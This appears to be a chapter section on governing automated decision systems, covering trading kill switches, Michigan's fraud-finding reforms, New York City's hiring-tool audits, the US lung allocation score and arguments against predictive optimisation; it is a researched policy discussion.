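Trading software can send orders faster than anyone can read them, so European regulators require limits that work without a person approving each order. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) calls for checks before orders are sent, alerts during trading, and further checks afterwards. Article 12 also requires a "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

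The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) considers this essential because an algorithm may not behave as expected. Firms may still apply a rule badly. After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national regulators examined how firms were complying with the rules on pre-trade checks. ESMA then issued a briefing with more guidance on those checks and on areas such as testing and outsourcing, where it had seen national supervisors diverge.

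Other automated systems could use similar limits. Michigan's agency made about 500 fraud findings a week in 2014, up from an earlier average of fewer than 100. A limit of 200 findings a week would have halted the software early in the year, and somebody would have had to decide whether to restart it. That person might have concluded that the software was good at catching fraud, but they would at least have had a reason to review some case files.

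A limit of this kind constrains the system's behaviour without changing the metric, and it catches only errors that affect the quantity it limits. The hospital programme that chose patients by predicted cost could choose the wrong patients every year without exceeding a limit on volume, because it would still fill the same number of places. A kill switch also cannot reverse sales that have already been completed.

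### Michigan's reforms

The Associated Press' *State apologizes for fraud fiasco, wants to reduce penalties* (2017) reports that a new Michigan law barred the agency from finding that someone had committed fraud without human verification. The law also cut the agency's look-back period from six years to three, so that accused people would be more likely to have kept their records. In January 2017 a federal judge approved an agreement that halted collection from people accused under the old system until staff had reviewed each case and sent a new notice.

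In *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency also promised to send fraud decisions by post as well as email, write clearer forms, and delay collection while an appeal was pending. It would also make sure that employers' wage records let it assign wages to particular weeks.

The change to wage records does the most to correct the metric. Averaging a quarter's wages had created false discrepancies, and using weekly figures removes them before an examiner opens the file. Human verification comes later, and its effect depends on what the examiner is allowed to consider. An examiner who still had to treat a failure to respond as proof of intent would confirm the same mistakes, as staff did under the old system.

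The rule on pending appeals makes a wrong accusation less harmful. A family that keeps its wages during an appeal still loses time and sleep, but it can pay the rent.

Some of the values in the system were outside the agency's control. Wanda Stokes, the official in charge of the review, said that the state's penalties for unemployment fraud were the highest in the country, but that only legislators could lower them. The legislature had set the penalties and the agency could choose how readily its software accused people, but no single body had considered whether a fourfold penalty was tolerable for a system that so often accused people wrongly.

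### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's approach is to measure results and publish them. Its Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and notify candidates in advance.

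The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by each combination of the two, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool selects Black women at half the rate of White men could publish the ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under ordinary discrimination law.

The law also does not require the auditor to ask what the score predicts or whether that relates to job performance. A tool that picked applicants at random would get excellent ratios. The city's rules let auditors combine data from several employers, which can hide differences between jobs, as happened with the pymetrics software.

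In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website therefore cannot tell whether the company is ignoring the law, considers itself exempt or uses no such software, a situation the paper calls "null compliance".

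Enforcement has also relied heavily on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Rejected applicants are badly placed to complain because they may not know that software scored them. Regular inspections would avoid this weakness, but the law they enforced would still not regulate what the tools optimise.

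### How the United States chose its weights for lungs

The American system for allocating donated lungs is a rare case in which the public could help choose the weights in a formula. Before 2023, hospitals offered most lungs first to patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor, ranked by a score that combined urgency with expected benefit. A very sick patient just outside that radius had to wait behind healthier people inside it. On 9 March 2023 the national transplant network replaced the distance limit with a single score out of 100, the Composite Allocation Score.

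| What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival in the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 |
| Blood type, height or antibodies that make a match harder to find | 15 |
| Being easy and cheap to reach from the donor hospital | 10 |

A committee that included doctors and patients drew up the list of goals, then invited the public to compare them in pairs using the analytic hierarchy process. Participants say how much more important one goal in a pair is than the other, and software turns the answers into weights. With only two goals, someone who considered urgency three times as important as distance would give urgency 75 points and distance 25.

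The committee considered more than the average answer. Statisticians simulated how different weights would affect deaths, travel and access for particular groups, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a tool for exploring the trade-offs. The committee could see, for example, how many deaths it might prevent by giving distance less weight. It published a proposal and took comments, and the network's board approved the policy in December 2021.

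The weights are easy to argue about because anyone can work out how they affect the ranking, and a reader who disagrees with the result can say which weight to change. Suppose patient A has earned 80 per cent of the points for urgency and 40 per cent of those for survival after surgery, while patient B has earned 32 and 80 per cent, and the two are otherwise equal. With 25 points for each goal, A leads by 30 to 28. If urgency had 20 points and survival 30, B would lead by 30.4 to 28.

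The network's early monitoring showed more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, although lungs also travelled farther. Surgeons carried out 3,026 lung transplants in 2023, up from 2,692 in 2022. The new score can account for only part of the improvement, because the number of donors was also rising and hospitals were getting better at preserving lungs outside the body.

Monitoring also showed that patients with blood type O, who can receive lungs only from type O donors, were getting fewer transplants under the score than the committee had intended. The network changed the points for blood type in September 2023, about six months after the launch. PSC Support's account suggests that agreed changes to the UK liver score have taken much longer. Asking the public about a score's weights is of limited use if nobody can change them after seeing the results.

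The participants in the American exercise were volunteers, and people who knew about transplants were more likely to hear of it. A representative survey would avoid that problem but might create another, because people's answers depend on the setting. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asked 777 Americans about software used in health insurance, hiring, prison sentencing or mortgages. Participants preferred a human decision in three of the four settings. They disagreed about how much accuracy, privacy or protection from tampering to give up for fairness, and the trade-offs they would accept varied with the setting.

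To keep the questions simple, the survey described bias as favouring brunettes, and people may well answer differently when the bias concerns race. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a government could hold one consultation and use the answers for every system. The lung committee, by contrast, asked people about goals that applied specifically to lungs.

### Whether to optimise a prediction at all

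All these measures presuppose that the system will be used. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that an organisation should first have to justify using it. They define predictive optimisation as the use of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them based on those predictions. COMPAS, the child-welfare score in Allegheny County and the health-cost algorithm all fit this definition. Michigan's software does not, because people wrote its rules by hand.

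They raise seven objections:

1. An accurate prediction may not identify the decision that would help.
2. The target may be a poor measure of what the organisation cares about.
3. The people in the training data may differ from those the system will judge.
4. Many events in people's lives are hard to predict with any method.
5. Error rates will differ between groups in ways that adjusting the algorithm cannot fully cure.
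6. A real chance to contest decisions costs money and staff time, which uses up the savings.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues argue that the public has accepted these systems because developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. In their view, the objections undermine all of those promises and arise from the method itself, so a new system will probably have the same faults. They conclude that developers should have to answer the objections before anyone uses a system, rather than critics having to prove harm each time, and they supply 27 questions for this purpose.

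They looked for evidence of each objection in eight well-known applications, chosen from a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages. They found some evidence for all 56 pairings of objection and application, but for more than half the evidence was partial or circumstantial, coming from similar systems or from their own analysis. They attribute this largely to companies' secrecy. They also chose the eight applications because their consequences are serious, so the table is better evidence that the faults recur in important systems than that every new system will have them.

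The record of a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic supports moving the burden of proof to vendors. Epic claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the tool, and hundreds of American hospitals used versions of it before a 2021 study measured 0.63. If Epic had needed to show independent results before hospitals used the tool, patients would not have had to wait for outside researchers to test it.

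Wang and colleagues argue that the burden of justification should be heavier when a government runs the system, when people cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when the decision imposes something on people, such as detention. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday would have little to justify.

An obvious objection to refusing the software is that every decision procedure has faults, including whatever the software would have replaced. Human judgement can be inconsistent, slow and prejudiced, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and others simulated replacing New York City judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. They estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without more missed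 court dates. If gains anywhere near that size are possible, going without an algorithm also harms people, and nobody has to justify that harm.

The dispute over hip and knee replacements shows why this comparison is difficult. Kleinberg and others proposed using predicted deaths to decide which older Americans should have these operations. Reassigning the operations of the tenth of patients at highest predicted risk would avoid 10,512 operations on people who die within a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. Wang and colleagues object that nearly four in five of the refusals would be mistakes. A defender can answer that the operations would go to other patients who also need them. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much each patient gains from the operation, which the model does not predict.

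Wang and colleagues partly accept the reply, allowing that a flawed system may be legitimate if the alternatives would cause other serious harms. But organisations have alternatives besides an official's intuition. For scarce places, they could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, or use a few categories that people can understand. American states distributed the first Covid vaccines by categories such as age and occupation. Hospital staff got early doses partly because they were at risk and partly because many people thought they had earned them. A ranking by predicted deaths would not have included the second reason. The lung score combines the two approaches, with half its points for predictions and much of the rest for things like being a child or having donated in the past.

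The United States considered allocating kidneys purely by the number of years each patient was predicted to gain, but rejected the proposal partly because the predictions were weak, with an AUC of 0.68. Another worry was that the score would favour people whose kidneys failed young, which would give patients less reason to look after their kidneys.

The burden of proof could be combined with the comparison with people by requiring a developer to show that its system does better than the current procedure and better than a simple rule or a lottery. The organisation and the people affected would first have to agree on what "better" means, which is the hard part. If only missed court dates are counted, software trained to predict them has an advantage, and a judge gets no credit for releasing a mother whose children would otherwise have gone into care.
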